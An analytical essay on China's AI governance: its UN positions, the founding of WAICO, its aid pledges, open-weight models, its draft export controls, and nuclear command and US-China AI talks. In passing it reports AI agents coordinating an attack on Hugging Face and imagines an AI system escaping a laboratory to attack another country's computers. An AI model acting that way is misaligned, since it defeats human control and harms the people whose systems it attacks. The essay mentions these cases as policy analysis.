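Human rights are one limit on China's support for UN governance of AI, although China has not kept them out of UN texts on the subject. It co-sponsored the American resolution of March 2024, which called for an end to the use of AI systems that break human rights law. Its resistance is clearer in the statements it writes alone, where rights mostly belong to states rather than individuals, such as the right to develop AI and the right to choose a supplier. In a position paper for the General Assembly in September 2024, China wanted any framework to be based on "full respect for national policies and practices", much as it had in the 2023 Initiative.

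China's position on military AI is more mixed. The American resolution, the panel and the Dialogue all exclude it, so China was not alone in accepting that limit. In 2023 Zhang even suggested that the Security Council study the use of AI in conflicts. But China has been cautious about how far the UN should restrict AI weapons, as its votes on military AI show. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military use of AI was an "irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

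In their statements to the Security Council and the Dialogue, Chinese diplomats have asked for principles, frameworks, coordination and help for developing countries, but they have not proposed a UN body with the power to inspect a laboratory or order a company to stop training a model. Many other governments, including the United States, would reject such a body, so China has never had to say whether it would accept one.

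The scientific panel may test China's attitude sooner. It cannot give orders, but it can publish embarrassing facts. In September 2026 it described in detail how OpenAI's agents had coordinated their attack on Hugging Face. That report was about an American company and did China no harm. If the panel asked for evidence about a dangerous incident at a Chinese laboratory, China would have to choose between supporting the panel and protecting the company. Providing the evidence would hurt China's interests, and outsiders could see whether China had provided it.

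### Does an organisation in Shanghai contradict the position?

Ten days after the Geneva Dialogue began, states signed the agreement founding WAICO, which is not part of the UN. Wang had said there is "only one system and one set of rules", so it is fair to ask why China founded another organisation.

China says WAICO and the Dialogue complement each other. Ma told the UN in 2025 that China hoped they would reinforce each other. In July 2026, Fu Cong told diplomats in New York that WAICO would work on capacity building, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and uses of AI. Fu added, "We see the UN as the main channel and the main platform."

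This answer is reasonable for the practical work. At the same briefing, the Zambian diplomat Moses Jeres said most African countries lacked computing power more than ambition or talent, and he called the promises made in Shanghai on access to it "of real consequence", China Daily reported. A panel of scientists and an annual meeting cannot supply computing power. Having a main channel also doesn't rule out using others, and China has used another for its talks with the United States about AI incidents. WAICO is open to every state, so it does not obviously break China's rule against exclusive groups.

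The answer is weaker for "policy dialogue", because that is the purpose of the Global Dialogue. Basu expects China to use WAICO to form a common view among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Groups of states often do this, and it would keep the final negotiations in the UN. It would also give China's preferred wording a head start. China complains that the G7 gives Western rules a similar advantage.

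Amandeep Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology, told the same briefing that different initiatives should complement one another. He praised the Shanghai conference but said that "the UN should remain the inclusive home for AI governance". China could agree with this polite reminder without changing anything. Agreeing would be harder if WAICO began to write rules or safety standards on subjects that states were already discussing at the UN.

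## The World AI Cooperation Organization, training places and open models

China offers other countries three main things in AI: an organisation to join, training and other aid, and models that anyone can download. Chinese officials describe this help as international public goods. Economists use the term more narrowly, for things that people can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can easily be stopped from using. A published model fits that definition almost perfectly, but a training place doesn't, because only one person can fill it. However, Chinese companies make the models, and Xi didn't include the models in his July list of what China had provided. The government mostly just lets the companies publish them, and it could stop doing so.

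### From a proposal to a treaty

Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025. According to CGTN (2026), China's stated reasons were to practise multilateralism and to answer the Global South's call to close the gap in digital technology and AI. Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. By June 2026 China was speeding up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), and on 16 July Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the founding agreement.

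The whole process took ten days less than a year. Governments took more than two and a half years to negotiate the nuclear test ban treaty, which required some of them to give up the main tool of their weapons programmes. WAICO's quick creation suggests that its agreement requires little of members, though it may also mean that China had prepared well and that the idea was popular.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, Xinhua reported. Three days later, according to Xinhua, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and that this proved its sincerity and firm commitment. Four months is fast compared with the nuclear test ban treaty, which China has not ratified in thirty years. The difference is easy to explain because the test ban would stop China from testing nuclear weapons, whereas WAICO brings an international headquarters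 to Shanghai.

Russia's government published its own acceptance of the treaty on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China's government, the Russian news agency Sputnik reported. China therefore seems to keep the treaty's records, as host countries often do. Guo described starting the organisation's work as a task still to be done, so WAICO was probably not yet operating at the time of those remarks.

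### What WAICO can do

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. WAICO's job is to promote international cooperation on AI and its governance, and to keep the technology's development beneficial, safe and fair. The ministry's account does not cover how members will vote, who will fund the organisation, which internal bodies will run it or how many countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

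Those arrangements would reveal more about China's intentions than the aims do. If each member has one vote, China has accepted the same formal weight as Dominica, in keeping with its principle of sovereign equality. If votes depend largely on financial contributions, as they do at the International Monetary Fund, China could control the organisation while still describing it as a partnership. Funding is harder to interpret, because a host that pays most of the bills is being generous but also gains influence over staff and projects.

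The RCC, through which post-Soviet states cooperate on communications, gives a fuller list of functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). It lists the main ones as harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Technical standards are usually voluntary, so harmonising them is not a power to make law, but they can still shape a market. A health ministry that buys software under a shared standard will find it easiest to buy from a company that already meets it, and if Chinese engineers wrote most of the standard, that company will often be Chinese. Work on standards would also bring WAICO closer to the rule-making that China says belongs mainly in the UN.

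Neither the ministry nor the RCC says that WAICO can inspect laboratories, investigate accidents or limit what a member may build. If their accounts are complete on this point, China could found WAICO without accepting any new restrictions on its own AI.

### Who joined and who stayed out

China was one of the 29 original signatories. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) breaks down the others by region. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

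| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China and 12 others, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Malaysia and Pakistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | 10 countries | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

By 9 November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. Some, such as Russia, Belarus and Iran, are on poor terms with the West and had obvious reasons to join. Friendship with China is a weaker explanation for Brazil and Indonesia, which are large democracies that deal with both China and the United States, and for Vietnam, which has a long-running dispute with China over the South China Sea. Brazil sent a cabinet minister, Esther Dweck, to the signing, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país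 a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

The United States, Canada, Britain, the members of the European Union and most of the Global South did not sign in July. Thirteen of Africa's 54 countries had signed by the end of the month, and Mexico and Argentina were among the many Latin American countries that had not. More than 140 governments had co-sponsored China's 2024 UN resolution on capacity building, roughly four times as many as signed up to WAICO. Co-sponsoring a resolution requires no ratification or fees, while joining an organisation may require both and may also annoy the United States. Many governments may like what China says about AI without wanting to commit themselves to its institution. Some may also still be deciding, since four months is a short time.

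The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which launched in late 2025 and brings American allies and partners together on AI supply chains. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) lists Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India among its signatories. It also quotes George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, who sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica. That doesn't fit WAICO's origin, because Li proposed the organisation months before Pax Silica began. But by July 2026 the two groups were easy to compare, and China could point out that it had opened its own to every country. A government that wants access to both American chips and Chinese training has no obvious reason to choose between them, unless the United States or China forces it to.

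### The July 2026 pledges

The day after the signing, Xi announced three forms of aid for the next five years. China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes. It would develop centres for applying AI with six organisations: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. It would also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese AI weather-warning system.

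These promises are much more precise than anything in the 2023 Initiative. Two have a number and all three have a deadline, so outsiders will be able to check the results in 2031, though they will have trouble deciding what counts. A "training opportunity" could be a two-year degree or an afternoon seminar. A centre could be a laboratory with its own computers or an existing office with a new name. Xi did not mention money, staff or locations.

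The training is also thin once one divides it up. Spread over five years and about 130 developing countries, 5,000 places come to fewer than eight per country per year:

5,000 places ÷ 5 years ÷ 130 countries ≈ 7.7

Training eight well-chosen officials a year could make a real difference to a small government writing its first AI rules, but it would do little for a country the size of Nigeria. The programme is unlikely to be expensive. If each place cost $10,000, a figure assumed here for illustration, all 5,000 would cost $50 million. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) puts the value of China's core AI industries at about $175 billion in 2025, so the training would cost about 0.03% of that. The Chinese government says it sent its neighbours over $4 billion during the financial crisis of the late 1990s, when China was far poorer.

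The aid costs China little, but its value to the recipients depends on what they lack. The weather system may be the most useful of the three, because a few hours' warning of a flood can save many lives, and the recipients will soon find out whether it works. The pledges are weak evidence about China, however, because a government that only wanted goodwill, contacts in foreign ministries and future customers for its companies would probably make them too.

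WAICO is the best example so far of a promise that China has kept. Li proposed it, and a year later it had a treaty and members. In his July speech, however, Xi did not say how many people had been trained or projects completed under the 2024 capacity-building plan. A month later, Sun claimed that a responsible major country "always delivers on its promises". That would be easier to accept if the government published these figures every year, along with what the participants had studied and for how long.

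### What others gain from open models

Chinese companies have become the main source of powerful open-weight models. Ng and Chan describe three that were current in July 2026: DeepSeek's V4 Pro, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which the start-up Moonshot released to coincide with the Shanghai conference. Moonshot said that K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would be the world's largest open-source model. The leading American companies keep most of their models closed and usually charge more.

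A university in Nairobi that downloads an open model from Moonshot can run it without sending data abroad, adapt it to Swahili and study how it works. The university also keeps its copy if relations with China worsen or Moonshot goes bankrupt. A closed service can't offer that security, however good its terms, because the company can always cut off a customer.

Memory requirements limit who can run the largest open models. At one byte per parameter, K3 needs 2.8 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200, a common chip for this work, has 141 gigabytes, so a user would need about 20 of them to hold the model. Compression can halve that number, but serving many people at once raises it. Many universities and governments in poor countries do not have such equipment. They would have to use a smaller model or pay a company to run K3 for them, and the model's developer is often best placed to sell that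 service.

A free model also brings a young Chinese company worldwide attention, outside programmers who find its faults, and foreign users who may later pay for support. It makes it harder for American rivals to charge high prices, too. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of experts' comments on the July conference, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes that China has a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency" on its technology while the United States lacks cheap open alternatives.

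Open models are less likely to create dependency than chips, cloud services and staff who have learned only one company's tools, because a user can modify an open model or replace it with an American or French one. China's training places could add to this dependency. Developing countries run a similar risk with American suppliers, most of whose leading models they cannot download.

Anthropic and some other American companies accuse Chinese developers of illicit "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a better one to copy its abilities. Ng and Chan report that Beijing calls the accusation "groundless". If it is true, users of the Chinese models still benefit, but part of what they receive came from companies that never agreed to share it.

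### Do open models help hackers?

A more serious charge is that open release helps criminals. A company that runs a closed model can refuse a request for attack code, watch for suspicious accounts and ban them. It can no longer do these things once it publishes the model, because anyone with enough skill can train the refusals away and run the model in private. The company also cannot recall the copies.

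There is some evidence for this. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

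If hackers can buy resold access to closed models, withholding open models would prevent only some of their attacks. The harm caused by open release is therefore limited to the attacks that would not have happened without it. Nobody has measured how many there are. The number will probably grow as open models improve, because a company can tighten its checks on who uses a closed model, but a published model can't be recalled.

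The charge falls mostly on China because the best open models are Chinese, though it applies to other countries' open models too. Two of the government's promises also conflict. The 2023 Initiative called for open-source release and asked developers to keep AI under human control, but a developer has little control over a model that strangers run on their own machines.

### The draft export controls

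On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

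Writing in DigiChina in July, before the draft appeared, Schaefer gave two reasons why Chinese companies might not keep publishing their best models. Training costs keep rising, so the companies need more revenue, and stronger models are more dangerous to release. Schaefer expected stricter rules on what they could publish. Also in DigiChina, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin noted media reports of possible restrictions but could not tell whether officials feared unsafe AI or the leakage of Chinese know-how. The draft is consistent with either concern.

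The exemption for open source is better for foreign users than a general ban, but it protects existing models more than new ones. Models that are already public can stay public, and China could hardly have recalled them. If publishing a new model counts as exporting a listed technology, its developer will need a licence, though perhaps a simple one, and an official will decide whether the model can be released openly. Much will depend on how the ministry defines "exporting" and "listed technology", and on how often it refuses licences.

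The government gave up little by including the exemption. Open release helps Chinese companies win users abroad, so a government acting purely from self-interest would also want to preserve it. Leaving websites, apps and programming interfaces uncontrolled also protects the companies' foreign sales. The draft restricts running a listed model on servers outside China, the arrangement that gives a foreign customer the most independence. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the "digital sovereignty" that Jia Guide had promoted in Geneva three months earlier, because a customer who reaches a model only through an interface cannot stop the supplier from switching it off.

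China can partly defend its consistency. It criticises American controls for stretching the idea of national security too far and for aiming to hold other countries back. Chinese controls that applied to every buyer and targeted only dangerous uses would avoid the second criticism, and might be what one would expect of a responsible major country with powerful technology. The first criticism is harder to avoid, because "computing clusters" is a broad category and Washington also says that it controls only the most sensitive technology. In July Xiao, of Tsinghua University, listed export controls on advanced chips and rules that keep data inside a country among the barriers creating new digital divides. China already had strict data rules of this kind, and it has now proposed export controls of its own.

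If a Chinese company builds a model that is clearly better than its American rivals, officials will have to decide whether to license its publication. Approval would suggest that the promise of openness had some force, because publishing would give away an advantage that China could otherwise keep. Refusal would be ambiguous, because officials could be concerned about hackers or want to keep the lead. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, leans towards predicting that China would put its lead first. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, quotes him as saying that China wants access to other countries' models, chips and talent "because that is what it needs at this stage".

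### Who accepts the claim

António Guterres attended the signing and warmly welcomed WAICO the next day. According to Xinhua, he called it a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". His recognition is valuable because the UN secretary-general had no need of Chinese training places. It is also limited, because a secretary-general usually encourages cooperation among member states, and the agreement's reference to the UN Charter made it easy for him to approve. In Xinhua's report, he does not call China responsible or compare its conduct with anyone else's.

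President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan praised China's leadership and suggested that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI. Kazakhstan is a founding member and China's neighbour, so its praise was to be expected. Praise was also to be expected from the foreign guests in *World AI Conference* (Wu, 2026), a report for Chinese state television. They had chosen to attend the conference and speak to the host country's broadcaster, so they are a poor sample of world opinion.

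The signatures are better evidence than the speeches, but they show only that the governments joining WAICO accept China as a useful provider and a respectable partner to be seen with. Those governments may not trust Chinese AI or believe that China's own laboratories are safe. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, says China's offers to protect poorer countries from exclusion probably appeal to the leaders and citizens of places without advanced AI laboratories, which is most of the world. Costigan has no polling to support this, but the membership list is consistent with it.

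Costigan doubts that China would keep to its principles when they became inconvenient. Costigan's example is Taiwan, which is building its own language model with local data, the languages of its ethnic minorities and traditional Chinese characters, partly to depend less on Chinese technology. China says that AI should respect cultural diversity, yet Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project. The example is a good one because China would reply that Taiwan is not a country, which would show that its respect for diversity covers the cultures of recognised states better than those of people it claims to govern. Costigan also thinks that China's economic power is making its claim to be a developing country harder to sustain.

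Schaefer's doubts are more practical. Schaefer writes that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology have not been very successful, and that WAICO, although it offers more than most, would need a broader range of members to be convincing. Nine more countries have joined since the founding ceremony. Vietnam and Georgia broaden the range somewhat, but none of the eight that signed at the end of July is a leading AI power or a Western ally of the United States.

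The Strategist is harsher, describing China's efforts as "largely self-serving" and warning that China wants to export rules that ignore human and political rights. The 2023 Initiative gives that warning some support because it never mentions human rights, though a training course or a weather system need not carry political values. The Strategist also cites the treaty against weapons in space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014, which few governments supported. That comparison already looks too pessimistic as a forecast for WAICO, which 38 governments joined within four months. But the space treaty would have required countries to give up possible weapons, while WAICO offers them training. China has so far shown that it can recruit governments to share benefits, but it has not yet asked WAICO's members to accept a limit on their AI or offered to accept one first.

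Xiao's defence includes the argument that governance succeeds when countries build institutions that can carry out their declarations. By that standard, which is a fair one, WAICO needs a budget, a staff and some finished projects. Its members will be the first to notice if these do not come. Because these are the countries China claims to be helping, it would find their criticism harder to dismiss than criticism from Australia or the United States.

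## Human control of nuclear weapons and talks with the United States

China has accepted one limit on its own use of AI, which is that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed this when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. How much this one-sentence promise rules out depends on what else AI might do in a nuclear force before anyone makes that decision.

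### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the systems a state uses to detect an attack and to decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a paper from RSIS, a graduate school of international studies in Singapore, describes functions from watching for threats to planning and carrying out commands. AI could help with nearly all of them.

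Early-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars track approaching objects. An AI model could learn to distinguish a missile from a space launch or a forest fire faster than an analyst can. AI could also help intelligence staff judge the enemy's intentions by combining satellite pictures, intercepted messages and troop movements into an estimate of whether an attack is coming. It could advise leaders by proposing targets and predicting how the enemy would respond. Finally, a state could let software order the launch, with or without a person to confirm it.

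Hardly anyone defends letting software decide a launch, but using AI in the earlier stages is more tempting, and the risks are easier to miss. RSIS points out that there is little data for training models for this work, so a model that does well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An enemy could also tamper with the training data to make a model ignore a particular threat, and this would be hard to detect because nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems are secret and isolated. People under pressure may also trust a model because its output looks more objective than a colleague's judgement.

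Some arithmetic shows how a very accurate warning system can still mislead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model examines 100,000 harmless events a year and mistakes only one of them for an attack. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand, and that the model would never miss it. Then, when the alarm sounds:

P(real attack) ≈ 0.001 / (0.001 + 1) ≈ 0.1%

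About 999 of every 1,000 alarms would be false, but an officer who knew only that the model correctly classified 99.999% of harmless events would probably believe an alarm.

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system, which did not use AI, mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because an attack with only five missiles made no sense. A leader who receives only a model's conclusion may have no such reason to doubt it, even though a human still formally makes the decision.

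### One sentence from Lima

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, quotes China and the United States' promise to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments reported the promise in their own accounts of the Lima meeting, so neither can easily disown it. The White House's account added that the two leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China had been asking major countries for something very similar since its 2021 position paper, so Chinese diplomats could recognise the phrase as theirs.

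Either country would clearly break the promise by building a machine that could start a nuclear attack on its own, but the wording leaves much else open. The word "decision" does not obviously cover early warning, analysis or advice. The sentence does not specify which human must be in control, so a president, a committee or a submarine captain would satisfy it. A leader could also decide during a crisis that a machine should retaliate if the capital were destroyed. A human would then have made the decision, but hours before the launch and without knowing the circumstances. Neither government offered a way to check compliance, and a summary of a meeting creates no legal duty.

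France and Britain have made a broader promise. The same resolution quotes their policy of keeping "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers early warning and advice, and "executing" covers the transmission of orders. Two months before Lima, China declined to endorse a text with similar language at a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). It may therefore have cared about the narrower wording at Lima, about making the promise with the United States alone, or both.

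### How the two governments got there

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials held one meeting on the subject during Biden's presidency, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Earlier that month, a State Department official had publicly urged China and Russia to promise, as the United States, Britain and France had already done, that humans would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

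China and the United States held a first round of talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023. On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry said it was suspending discussion of a second round because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan. China had also put Taiwan first when it vetoed UN missions in Guatemala and Macedonia in the 1990s. The suspension suggests that China saw nuclear talks partly as a favour it could withdraw, although a lower risk of nuclear war would benefit China as much as the United States.

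Four months later, in Lima, Xi accepted the sentence on human control. The dispute over Taiwan had not eased, so he probably accepted it because it required less of China than arms control talks would have. Talks would have brought questions about how many warheads China was building and why. The promise on human control required no figures or inspectors, and Xi could make it in person beside the US president.

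### What the promise cost China

China gave up very little by agreeing to human control of nuclear weapons. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, it has said that it will never use them first. A country that plans only to retaliate needs weapons that can survive an attack more than it needs speed, so it has time for a person to decide. China has also traditionally kept most of its warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. Authority over them rests with the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The Communist Party guards its control of the military closely and was never likely to let software order a nuclear strike.

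The sacrifice was arguably larger than it looks. Under tight central control, an enemy might destroy the leadership before it could give any orders, so the Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system, known as Perimeter, that would still let its forces retaliate. China has fewer weapons and concentrates authority in very few people, which arguably gives it more reason than the United States to want something similar. If its generals had asked for such a system and Xi had refused, the sacrifice would have been real. But no evidence of such a dispute has emerged, whereas Johnston's interviews showed that the army lost the argument over the nuclear test ban. A system like Perimeter, in which people took part, might not even break the promise.

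The promise may become harder to keep as China's nuclear forces grow. China has more than 600 warheads, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. The US Defense Department estimated China's total in the low 200s in 2020 and expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. China has also built some 300 new missile silos. An enemy can find silos from space and aim at them, so a government that fears losing its missiles may want to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack, which would leave it half an hour at most to act. The department believes that China is building the satellites and radars it would need to do this. These are a rival's estimates, but commercial satellite images also show the silos.

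China could adopt this practice, called launch on warning, without formally breaking either of its promises, because a person would still decide whether to launch and the launch would respond to an attack already under way. But if the alarm were false, China would have used nuclear weapons first by mistake. Its no-first-use policy would therefore be only as reliable as its warning system, a part of NC3 that the Lima sentence does not mention. A broader promise of human control would cover that system and restrict China's armed forces more.

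### China abstains on resolution 80/23

The General Assembly voted on 1 December 2025 to adopt a broader version, resolution 80/23. The resolution demands human "control and oversight" of NC3 systems, including any that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that affirm and implement this, and that rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It invites them to explain to "relevant forums" how they carry out these policies. The resolution isn't binding and doesn't ban AI from NC3.

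The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. RSIS reports that none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted yes. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United States, Russia, Britain and France, the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, voted no, as did Israel and North Korea. The American vote was odd because the resolution's preamble praised the Lima promise, at least implicitly, and urged other governments to make similar ones.

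The states that voted no had different reasons. Russia thought that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly did. The three Western powers objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI in NC3. RSIS reports only that China's reasoning was "similar to that of the other" nuclear states, which leaves unclear whether China agreed with Russia about the forum or with the Western powers about the benefits. Agreement with Russia would be more awkward for China, which insists that the UN should be the main place to govern AI.

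China may have had a reasonable objection to the request for openness. A small nuclear force deters attack partly because an enemy doesn't know where all of it is, so secrecy is more valuable to China than to the United States. But the resolution allowed for this by asking governments to share information voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". China already publishes its no-first-use policy, and it could have added a paragraph on AI without revealing where its missiles are.

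The theory of social influence, under which governments respond to praise and shame, may explain why China abstained when the other recognised nuclear powers opposed the text. Many of the 118 supporters were developing countries, the group whose approval China most wants. Abstaining let China avoid voting against them, but it still withheld its support, although the central demand went only one step beyond what Xi had accepted a year earlier. A government acting purely for show would probably have abstained too, since abstaining let it look more moderate than its rivals and keep its freedom of action.

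| Text | What humans should control | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| French and British policy | Everything critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision | Has made no equivalent promise |
| China–US promise, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | NC3 systems, including those with AI | Abstained |

The resolution put the subject on the provisional agenda of the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026. If a new text comes to a vote there, China can show that its position has changed simply by voting yes. That vote would be more convincing if China also published the policy that the 2025 text requested. Another abstention would be harder to explain than the first, because Xi has spent much of 2026 calling for AI to remain under human control.

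### A new dialogue in 2026

The two governments did not resume regular AI talks until Donald Trump's second term. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said that the leaders had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the two countries the "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that their negotiators discussed AI again in September during economic talks. Unlike in Geneva, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led for the United States, and AI had become part of a relationship that also included tariffs, farm exports and chips.

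Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later produced two agreements on AI, one to set up the dialogue and one to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, but the White House called the technology "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name, and China called it AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's claim that the two sides had agreed to use the new term. The difference in name is trivial, but it shows that an American account of what China has agreed to may not match what China is willing to put in writing.

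China's foreign ministry also said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw these steps as an effort to make relations less dependent on the two leaders. This would matter because a crisis channel would be of little use if it worked only when relations were good, and China has cut off military contacts before when they were bad. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

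Another difficulty with the AI channel, as Berkowitz notes, is that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or how much each side would reveal. A clear case might be an AI system that escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other. The first country's government would have a strong reason to warn its rival quickly, in case the rival thought the attack was deliberate, but it would have to admit that it had lost control of its technology. If China gave such a warning about one of its own laboratories before anyone else found out, that would be strong evidence of constraint, because a government concerned only with appearances would be tempted to keep quiet.

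The White House had promised the next session "by November" and China had promised it "in November", but it is unclear whether it took place. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent had spoken of "establishing a new dialogue" and of a channel that the two countries were still setting up, but in its account he did not mention a session. Eight days later Xi told Trump that the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" on AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which does not mention a session either. Officials may have met without announcing it. If they did not meet, both governments would be responsible for missing the date.

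Analysts had doubted in September that the talks would go far. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe. But both had also declared AI valuable for global competition, she said, which made it very difficult for them to take "aggressive action together".

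### The understanding that Bessent reported

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it: that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

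These versions differ a good deal in scope. "Any military decisions" would include a drone choosing a single target or software deciding where to send fuel. "Major military operation" might cover little beyond the start of a war, which no government is likely to leave to a machine. In all three versions, the understanding is broader than the Lima promise because it extends well beyond nuclear weapons. But being "involved" is weaker than being in control, since an officer who approves a model's list of targets at a rate of one every few seconds is still involved.

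China's published account of the meeting does not confirm what Bessent said. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it presented this as Xi's own proposal, did not report that Trump agreed, and did not mention military decisions. China could therefore support the general principle and still deny that it had promised anything about its military.

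Bessent may have applied Xi's general phrase to the armed forces, which would be easy to do because Xi's "always" makes no exception for them. Or Xi may have privately agreed to something that China preferred not to publish. The first explanation requires less guesswork, but Bessent described the understanding in more detail than one would expect from a misheard slogan. Either way, the reported understanding is weaker evidence of a Chinese commitment than the Lima promise, which both governments put in writing. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, a week after Bessent's interview, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

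China could easily settle the matter by confirming Bessent's account or publishing its own. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If China stays silent there too, other governments will have only an American official's account of the understanding and will struggle to hold China to it.

### Being treated as America's equal

China has gained something from these talks even where they had little substance. In the early 2010s Xi pressed Washington for a "new type" of relationship between major countries, which the United States never endorsed. In May 2026 he asked Trump whether they could create "a new paradigm of major-country relations" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). By November Xi was saying that they had found the right way to get along "as two major countries".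 Ng reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump had received him the same way in September.

American officials now use similar language. According to Sputnik's paraphrase, Bessent wanted the United States and China to show how two major countries could combine competition with "responsible leadership". After Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for the first three-way summit of their countries, China could cite Trump as well. Xiong (2026), in *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump*, reports that Trump said the three countries, as nuclear powers, had a special responsibility for world peace.

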